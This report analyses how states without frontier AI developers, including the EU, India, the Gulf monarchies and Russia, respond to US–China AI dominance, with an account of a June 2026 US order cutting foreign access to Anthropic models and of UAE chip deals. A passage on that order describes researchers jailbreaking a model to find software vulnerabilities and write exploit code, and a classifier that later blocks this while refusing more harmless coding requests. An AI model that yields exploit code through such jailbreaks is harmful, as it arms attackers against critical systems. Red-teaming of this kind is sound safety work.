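# How excluded powers respond to the US–China race in frontier AI

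## The race, the states outside it and the choices they have

The United States and China build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and control most of the computing power behind them. Every other country either uses American or Chinese AI or makes something weaker. Many of these countries are small or poor and never had a choice. But Russia, India, the Gulf monarchies and the European Union (EU) have enough money, military strength, market size or scientific talent to matter, even though they cannot lead the race. They are excluded powers, meaning states (or, with the EU, a union of states) that have substantial economic or military weight but no frontier AI developer of their own.

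Policy writers more often say "middle powers" than "excluded powers". *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, applies the term to countries that cannot compete with the two leaders in AI but still aim to influence its development and governance. "Middle power" is an odd label for Russia, a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and "excluded" avoids that problem.

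### What a frontier model takes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the standard rises every few months. Building one mainly requires compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres and power that run them. Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) put the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for more than 60% of that total. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip.

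The chips need electricity on the scale of a city. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a campus at New Carlisle that Amazon and the AI company Anthropic share. It can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with San Diego's average use of about 800.

According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), five American technology companies will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital projects this year, much of it on AI. Private AI investment in the United States was nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the $12.4 billion reported for China, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. National AI projects elsewhere often cost a few billion dollars.

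Talent is mobile and harder to count. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million. At the time, people in Britain took the sale as a compliment to British research, but Chatham House now regards it as a major strategic loss.

The record a latecomer has to match also keeps rising. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace holds, a government that takes two years to build a data centre matching today's record will finish when the record is about eleven times higher.

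### How far ahead the leaders are

Estimates of each country's share of AI compute depend on whether one counts chips by location or by owner. In May 2025, about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China, according to Epoch AI. Its ownership data show that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses the same ownership data but measures compute in units of power, puts China's share at about 11%. Its scenario for 2031 gives China 15%, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%, which leaves a little under 70% for the United States. These shares are planning assumptions, and a few very large projects in the Gulf or Asia could change them.

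The two leaders are themselves far apart in the scale of their AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, describes one of China's largest, a site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes the world's largest by computing capacity, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.1 million. The Chinese site has about 7% of the American site's capacity.

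Horinger's smaller power supply and budget partly explain why it has less computing power than Colossus 2. It has 170 megawatts for its computers against 946 at Colossus 2, and it cost $6.4 billion against $35.8 billion, or 18% in both cases. Huawei, which owns the chips at Horinger, also gets only roughly two-fifths as much computing from each megawatt and each dollar. China struggles to make good chips and to make enough of them. The tightest limit at present is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it to use as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing per unit of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these estimates put the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes in 2028 at around a hundredth of Nvidia's.

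The gap between the United States and China is much smaller in models. South Korea's science ministry, cited by Brookings, counted 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, which ranked third. This is a crude measure because it gives a modest model the same weight as a record-breaking one. When Poleg, who publishes a data dashboard, weighted a similar list by training compute, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of the total. The difference between China's position in models and in chips still matters to other countries, because China can give away good models at almost no cost to itself but has few advanced chips to spare.

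Excluded powers hold parts of the AI supply chain. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) splits the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity, and records which countries take part in each. American and Chinese firms hold several positions in most or all of the layers. Most European countries hold several positions in fewer layers, and many Gulf, South American and African countries hold only a few, often in one or two layers. Some of these positions are chokepoints, steps that few can perform and others cannot do without. The clearest example is the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

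Liu and Turobov also separate what a country's firms do from what happens on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position held by its companies and four on its territory. Neither connection by itself gives a government control, which matters for states that host foreign-owned data centres.

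### What widens the gap and what narrows it

The American government relies heavily on export controls, which are rules that require government permission before chips, software or model access go to foreigners. Some of its rules cover chip-making equipment that foreign firms build with American technology, so a Dutch or Japanese company may need American permission to sell its own product. The controls on chips hold China back a good deal. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The rules also change without much notice. In 2025 the American government began requiring a licence to sell another Nvidia chip, the H20, to China, and later reversed the requirement.

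Distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, can help developers who are behind catch up. They need the stronger model's answers but not its inner workings, so ordinary paid access can be enough. The resulting model is usually weaker than the original but costs far less than starting from scratch. Laboratories try to detect and block distillation by rivals, and how long any lead lasts will depend partly on how well they succeed.

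An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter it, and nobody can take it back. Chinese companies publish open-weight models close to the frontier, which gives excluded powers a fallback, though everyone else has it too. A state that adopts one of these models still needs chips to run it.

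### Four ways to respond

Hedging means keeping ties to both rivals, so that neither can do ruinous harm by withdrawing. Siding with a bloc means accepting one rival's conditions in return for its technology or protection. This is close to what Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) called "bandwagoning", or joining a stronger state, although siding with a bloc also includes staying with an existing protector. Waltz contrasted bandwagoning with balancing against the stronger state by arming or finding allies. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that balancing is the normal response and that states bandwagon mostly when they are weak and have no useful allies within reach.

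Hedging entered the field later, largely through work on Southeast Asia. Governments there were trading with China, keeping security ties with the United States and declining to choose between them, and neither of the older terms described this well. Cheng-Chwee Kuik's study of Malaysia and Singapore, *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), defined it as pursuing several policies whose effects are meant to offset one another when stakes and uncertainty are both high. A hedging state accepts fewer benefits from each side than a loyal partner would get, in exchange for some protection against risk.

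A state that hedges between the US and China also depends on both of them tolerating it. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a great power that expects AI to decide wars will closely guard its systems from third countries as well as from its rival. Hedging therefore becomes harder as the race becomes more military.

The third response is to build a sovereign model, one that a state trains or runs under its own legal and physical control. Governments differ on how much control that takes. Japan's Noetra project, for example, is developing Japanese models for robots and factories but plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules. "Sovereign AI" is a looser term. Chatham House uses it for a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its interests, and considers full self-sufficiency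 out of reach even for the United States and China.

The last choice is spoiling. A spoiler is an actor, inside or outside an agreement, that gains from the agreement's failure and acts to cause it. An excluded power might also obstruct the race itself. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that advanced economies outside the two leaders have misjudged how fast AI is moving and are mishandling their positions as a result. A government that discovers late that it has nothing to bargain with may decide that its best remaining option is to slow the others down.

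The Chatham House paper lists four options that only partly overlap with these responses: specialising in one segment of the supply chain, aligning with one of the two leaders, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging.

In the Chatham House paper, "align" means siding with a bloc. (In AI research, "alignment" usually means the fit between a system's behaviour and what people intend.) The paper presents the United Arab Emirates as the model case but acknowledges that a junior partner loses access to the rival bloc's technology and has little room to manoeuvre if its patron's priorities shift. It calls this option a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to provide access.

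The paper uses "hedge" to mean buying from several suppliers, keeping their systems interchangeable and building at home only where independence is essential, which is broader than hedging between Washington and Beijing. Its main example is Japan, which combines American chips and cloud services with Japanese telecoms firms and Japanese-language models, and uses hardly any Chinese technology. This protects Japan more from reliance on a single company than from reliance on the United States. If Washington cut off access, most of the Japanese arrangement would suffer at once. The paper also warns that hedging takes scarce expertise and can make every supplier suspicious.

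Specialising is best understood as a way for a state to gain bargaining power before it sides or hedges, since the paper advises governments to trade what they are good at for guaranteed access to models or compute. Sharing can produce a jointly owned sovereign model, modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus, or just a stronger buyers' club. The paper omits spoiling, as one would expect from advice to governments, but a full account of what states might do has to include it.

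### Which response pays, and when

An excluded power's best response depends on two variables, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, which Winter-Levy (2026) wrote with Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The first is the speed of progress at the frontier. The second is the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and open or cheap alternatives. The paper considers two values of each variable, which gives four possible worlds.

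| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Faster progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. More compute keeps bringing large gains, the laboratories manage to stop distillation, and American export controls hold. The United States then has the means and the motive to ration its best systems. Winter-Levy suggests that some middle powers may do best to hold a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. Siding with the United States makes sense for a state that supplies something the Americans need. Hedging loses much of its value, because the Chinese alternative falls further behind each year and a sovereign model is out of date by the time it is released. States with nothing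 to trade have the strongest reason to spoil.

The two variables are enough to work out roughly how the responses would fare in the other three worlds. In Tiered Access, the best models are worth much more than the rest, but the frontier moves slowly enough for governments to negotiate over access. Siding should do well, since a place in the upper tier keeps its value for years. Forethought, a research organisation, lists several ways to secure that place: hosting data centres for frontier companies, buying stakes in them, and using so much of their AI that cutting the country off becomes expensive. A group of rich states might catch up with the slower frontier, so a shared sovereign model is less far-fetched here than in Chokepoint World.

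In Adopt for Advantage, the gentlest of the four, good models are cheap and plentiful, and the winners are the countries that put them to use. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, see adoption in government and the economy as the contest in which middle powers can compete and even lead. A state that had accepted heavy conditions for access to frontier models would have given up more than it needed to. It would sacrifice little by hedging, and adapting an open-weight model would give most governments as much sovereignty as they need.

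In Transform or Die, the models are just as easy to get but improve very fast. Access is then a smaller problem than how quickly a country can adapt, because one whose firms and ministries take a decade to reorganise will fall behind one that takes two years. Hedging still helps a country get models, but it doesn't stop terrorists and hostile states from getting them too.

There is no agreement on which world is coming. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect performance to keep rising predictably with size, data and compute, while other researchers are more sceptical. The premium on the best models probably differs from task to task. Translating forms or answering farmers' questions may need only a free model, while finding flaws in a power grid's software before an attacker does may need the best model available. If so, a country can be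 in both Adopt for Advantage and Chokepoint World, and it might sensibly hedge for most purposes and side with a bloc for a few.

Winter-Levy argues that leverage at a chokepoint is useful in nearly every future. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a June 2026 workshop, adds that a state may be able to use such leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers. A chokepoint is therefore more useful as a deterrent than as a weapon.

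### What depends on the choice

The choices excluded powers make also affect other countries. One of the most important effects for AI safety is proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI capability to more states and to non-state groups. A government adds to proliferation if it publishes its sovereign model, or if it builds on open weights and strips out the safeguards. It may reduce proliferation if it accepts American security conditions in return for chips. Another important effect is on access to compute: who gets the chips, on what terms, and who can take them away.

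The third is verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI training, they would need to know about large computing sites in other countries as well as their own. Outsiders can already learn some of this. Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, and believes its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. It has more trouble finding sites below 100 megawatts. A giant campus in the Gulf would therefore be easier to monitor than the same number of chips spread across many small buildings.

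Excluded powers differ too much in means and aims for one prediction to fit them all. The Gulf states have capital and cheap energy but few positions in the supply chain, and they want to be near the front of the race. The EU has ASML and a market that foreign companies cannot ignore, and it tends to regulate technology. India has data that American companies want, and it needs cheap models in many languages. Russia has the fewest options of these powers because Western sanctions bar it from buying advanced chips openly.

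The Stanford FSI memo reports that debates about AI sovereignty in middle powers and emerging economies focus mainly on dependence and subordination, and that cyberattacks, engineered diseases and rogue AI systems have so far seemed remote by comparison. A safety agreement that protects only against catastrophe may therefore interest many of these governments less than one that also guarantees their AI supply. They became more worried about supply in June 2026, when the US government briefly cut off foreign access to one American company's best models.

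## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using the two newest models from Anthropic, a leading American AI company. The ban lasted 18 days. Officials in many countries already knew that Washington could cut off their access to American AI, but they had never had to manage without it.

### From a restricted model to a public one

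In early April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because attackers could use it as easily as defenders. The partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, used the model to check their own code. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would get access.

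That brought the total to about 200 partners. The new ones came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal listed India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. If they met Anthropic's security requirements, institutions in several excluded powers were therefore about to get a model that most Americans could not use.

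A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

### The order and its legal basis

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all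 customers, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence and without public consultation, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. This one applied to everyone in the world who was not an American citizen or permanent resident. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

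The department cited two legal authorities, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One is a regulation on exports for military-intelligence use in certain countries, including Russia and China (15 C.F.R. § 744.22). The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)).

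Neither of them settles whether using a model counts as an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's parameters or code, and the department had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department would probably reply that distillation lets users extract much of a model's ability from its answers. The Harvard essay finds this argument weak because people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version that runs on a computer, and the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as this kind of export.

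Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more willing to call the legal framework plausible. But he pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered it.

### The reasons given and Anthropic's objections

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The researchers had used a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

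Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the threat and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It then tested the Amazon technique on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the exploit code, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from something they could also get from China. Anthropic had a commercial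 interest in this conclusion, but the government published no technical evidence against it at the time.

The company also argued that nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

Some observers suspected a political motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had wanted to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon would not accept those limits. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The motive matters to foreign governments mainly because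 it affects how well they can predict future orders. If a domestic feud partly caused this one, they can hardly predict the next from their own conduct.

### First reactions abroad

A European Commission spokesman said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission then had to take up access with the White House because Anthropic could not grant it.

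President Macron of France called the order "strictly nationalist" at the G7 summit on 17 June. Newsday (2026) reported that he also pleaded for continued access and promised more money for French AI.

The British government lobbied for an exemption, but a source quoted in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* gave it "zero chance". Britain's AI minister said the country's AI capability was now the central question for national security.

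According to Fortune (2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded more mildly, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be at fault if it failed to diversify.

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the G7 meeting that all democratic countries should have access to models that can protect their critical infrastructure (PMIndia, 2026). Within days his government was planning AI infrastructure under domestic control. Gupta (2026) reported in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that by early July the IT ministry was testing critical software with frontier models from companies other than Anthropic.

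### GPT-5.6 and the return of access

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked its main competitor, OpenAI, to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

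OpenAI agreed to the request, which included no licence requirement or rule about nationality, and began a limited preview on 26 June. Most foreign users still had to wait. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners". The company released the model broadly on 9 July, after making what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "many changes" in talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

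Anthropic restored access in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let it restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 on 30 June, while Anthropic worked with the government to extend access to them.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions for lifting the restrictions. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to it. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or if the company breaks its commitments. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but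 refuses harmless coding requests more often. None of the reported conditions entitles foreign governments to a warning before any future cut-off.

### How controlling access differs from controlling chips

Export controls on chips work slowly. The R Street Institute points out that they depend on physical chokepoints and on inventories that officials can track. A country that loses its supply can keep using the chips it already has, and it falls behind over months or years as others install newer ones. Lifting the controls also takes time to help, because the country still has to buy the chips and build the data centres it went without.

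A government that controls access to a running model can have users cut off within hours, because the model stays on the company's servers and the company can stop answering their requests. Customers can't stockpile access. Restoring it is almost as quick, which probably makes a ban more tempting, because officials can impose one while they investigate and lift it if they turn out to be wrong. They can also use a ban in bargaining by offering to restore access the next day.

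The June order applied by nationality, whereas chip controls mostly depend on where the chips go and who will use them. It covered a French engineer in California but not an American in Paris. It also affected people who had never opened Anthropic's products. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that their sales platforms or coding tools might be sending requests to the banned models in the background. Hosting American-owned data centres does not protect a country from such an order if the models running in them are under American control.

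Access controls also have weaknesses. They can't restrict an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and customers can move to a rival if it offers something nearly as good. In June they also hurt Americans. The heads of Nvidia and Adobe were among those urging the administration to restore access, according to Reuters reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and there may be less pressure in Washington to end it quickly.

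### What a fallback is worth

A state that relies on American models can keep a fallback, such as a domestic model or an open-weight model on its own computers. Whether this is worth the money depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance of a cut-off in a given year
- *L*, the loss a cut-off would cause if the state had no fallback
- *s*, the share of that loss the fallback would cover
- *C*, the yearly cost of keeping the fallback ready

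On average the fallback saves *p* × *s* × *L* a year, so it pays for itself if that product is larger than *C*.

Suppose the yearly chance of a cut-off is 10% and the fallback costs $500 million a year. These figures and all those in the table are invented.

| | Loss without a fallback | Share covered | Average saving per year | Loss left uncovered | Worth $500 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
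| Small frontier premium | $10 billion | 70% | $700 million | $3 billion | Yes |
| Large premium because the frontier model has improved | $20 billion | 35% | $700 million | $13 billion | Yes |
| Large premium because the fallback has lost value | $10 billion | 20% | $200 million | $8 billion | No |

The uncovered loss is the frontier premium expressed in money, and the table shows two ways it can grow. In the second row, the best model has become much more useful while the fallback does the same work as before. The fallback still saves $7 billion in a cut-off, so it is worth keeping, but the state is now far more exposed. A fallback for translating official forms would probably fit this case.

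In the third row, the fallback is less useful. This could happen in cyber defence, where a model that was good enough last year may be little help against attackers with a better one. The saving falls to $2 billion per cut-off, so the fallback pays for itself only if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 25%, compared with about 7% in the first two rows. The state could spend more to keep its fallback close to the frontier, but that gets more expensive as the frontier advances.

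The calculation uses averages, but a government may reasonably pay more than the average saving to avoid a ruinous loss, as people do when they insure a house. It also treats *p* as known, and the main effect of the June order was to make officials raise their estimate of *p*. In the first row, a government would have reason to pay for a fallback if it put the chance at 10%, but not if it assumed 2%, because it would then expect to save only $140 million a year.

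### Whether the order made dependence untenable

Many politicians, including Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, took the order as proof that a country that depends on others for its technology can be unplugged overnight (Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The obvious objection is that foreign users regained access in less than three weeks.

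If losing access for a whole year would cost $10 billion, as in the first row of the table, an 18-day ban would cost about $490 million at the same daily rate. Even if such a ban happened every year, a fallback that covered 70% of the loss would save about $345 million a year, less than its yearly cost. The real loss in June was probably smaller still for most users, because the two models had been out for only three days and customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or to another American company's model. The case for an expensive fallback therefore depends on the possibility of a longer or wider cut-off, or of one during a crisis. The June order made these easier to imagine but gave little evidence of how likely they are.

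The reply is weaker for the most sensitive models, because months after the ban ended, foreign institutions had less access than their American counterparts to the best model for cyber defence. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, although comparable American organisations did get it beforehand, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency received the older Mythos 5 that same month. Anthropic has not explained why it left out the British institute, so the decision may be unrelated to the June order.

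"Untenable" is too strong for ordinary uses, where a cheap fallback is enough. Tom's Hardware reported that companies were already signing backup contracts for non-American open-weight models in June. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor Nolan interviewed, doubted that an all-out race would be worth its cost if Europe's models were only a few percentage points behind. The worry is more serious for cyber defence, because a good fallback may be beyond the means of any single excluded power.

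Such a state can also try to make a cut-off less likely. India asked Washington to promise no abrupt cut-offs and received an assurance in late June, according to headlines collected in OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). An assurance costs much less than building a domestic model, but Washington can withdraw it.

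## How the Emirates and Saudi Arabia sided with Washington in return for chips

India responded to the June order by asking Washington for an assurance. By then, the United Arab Emirates had spent two and a half years gradually giving up Chinese partners in return for American chips. Saudi Arabia made a looser version of the same bargain. Since July 2026, the Emirates has had easier access to American chips than its Gulf neighbours, but its main AI company's access is assured only until April 2027.

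### G42's break with its Chinese partners

The UAE carries out most of its side of the bargain through G42, an AI holding company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman and controlling shareholder, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company's decisions are hard to separate from state policy.

G42 initially hedged, with agreements with OpenAI and other American companies alongside extensive links to Huawei, the genomics company BGI and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Within weeks of a New York Times report on its Chinese ties in November 2023, G42 announced that it was dropping its Chinese suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (Lim, 2024).

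In January 2024 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) cited G42's relationships with Huawei and BGI. G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government or its military industry. By mid-February it had reduced its Chinese investments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

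Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, took a seat on its board and gained the right to audit how G42 used Microsoft's technology. G42 had removed Huawei equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud. A White House adviser, Tarun Chhabra, later welcomed the deal because it pushed Huawei out.

Abu Dhabi as a whole may not have withdrawn from China. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats, cites press accounts that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm. One account names the firm as Lunate, which is also in Abu Dhabi. If so, G42 kept its promise, but the money stayed in China through another Emirati firm.

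According to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), a 2022 American intelligence assessment found that G42 had passed technology to Huawei and that China had then used it to improve two missiles. G42 calls this "false and defamatory". The assessment helps explain American distrust, but it predates G42's break with China and doesn't show that G42 has cheated since.

### The framework of May 2025

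In its last days the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Countries in the top tier could buy unlimited AI chips, and those in the bottom tier could buy none. The Emirates was in the middle tier, which had caps on purchases.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, on the eve of the president's visit to the Gulf. This removed the caps, but older rules still required a licence for every sale of advanced chips to the Emirates or Saudi Arabia. Gulf buyers could now hope for far more chips, but officials would decide each sale case by case. The department first promised a replacement rule. In July 2026 it told Congress that it no longer planned one, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morgan Lewis.

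Two days after the withdrawal, the American and Emirati governments announced a partnership on AI. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes a 1-gigawatt data centre as the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the campus, and American companies would help operate it. The department presented the campus as a base for serving the nearly half of the world's population who live within 3,200 kilometres of it.

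In return, the Emirates agreed to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home, and to bring their national security rules closer to American ones, KSL reported in *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The two governments would also tighten checks on who uses the computing power. They reserved it for the big American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, according to the announcement reprinted in Semiconductor Digest.

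The best-known figure, 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, comes from unnamed sources who described a draft to Reuters (Malay Mail, 2025). The draft would let the Emirates import that many each year from 2025 through at least 2027, and perhaps until 2030. A fifth of them, 100,000 a year, would go to G42. Freifeld's *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* reports that American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the rest.

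The division of the chips matters as much as the total, because the company that runs them decides who may use them. Under the draft, American companies answerable to American authorities would have controlled most of the chips on Emirati soil, and G42, which answers to Sheikh Tahnoon, would have controlled a fifth.

### Licences and first deliveries

In October 2025 the United States approved the first licences, for chip sales worth billions of dollars, but only to American companies operating in the Emirates. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that G42, which had been left waiting, insisted that it could safely own the chips as well as house them.

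On 19 November, the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 and the same number to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. According to Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025), both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department would monitor them. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) gives the amount as computing power equal to 35,000 GB300 processors, Nvidia's best at the time.

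These quantities were small compared with what the two companies had discussed. G42 got about a third of its annual share under the draft. Humain's licence covered less than 6% of the 600,000 chips over three years that it had publicised.

Washington then asked to monitor G42's data centres. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's chips in breach of US export rules. According to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), a joint statement some weeks later described G42 and its American partners as still "exploring" the system, although a separate secure environment for regulated technology was already running.

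The chips arrived slowly. Humain received some in December 2025. By July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unpublished size, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which attributes the delay to infighting in the American bureaucracy and concern about China.

### The rule of 10 July 2026

American export rules sort countries into groups, and a country's group helps determine which sales to it need a licence. Until July the Emirates was in groups D:3 and D:4, which list countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, respectively. Under *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, the Commerce Department removed it from both and added it to A:5, a group that includes South Korea, India and many European countries.

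Exporters can normally use the Strategic Trade Authorization exception to ship many military and dual-use goods to A:5 countries without an individual licence, if they meet certain conditions. In the Emirates, they can use it only for approved recipients. The department treated AI chips in a similar way. It currently enforces the licence requirement for the most advanced chips only in certain country groups, including D:4, so moving the Emirates out of D:4 could have let almost any buyer there get the chips without a licence. The department instead kept the requirement for the whole country and exempted a short list of recipients.

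| Recipient in the Emirates | Needs a licence for advanced AI chips? | Can use Strategic Trade Authorization? | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Yes | None |
| Eight American companies and their subsidiaries | No | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor | Yes, but the department intends to review applications favourably | No | Does not apply |
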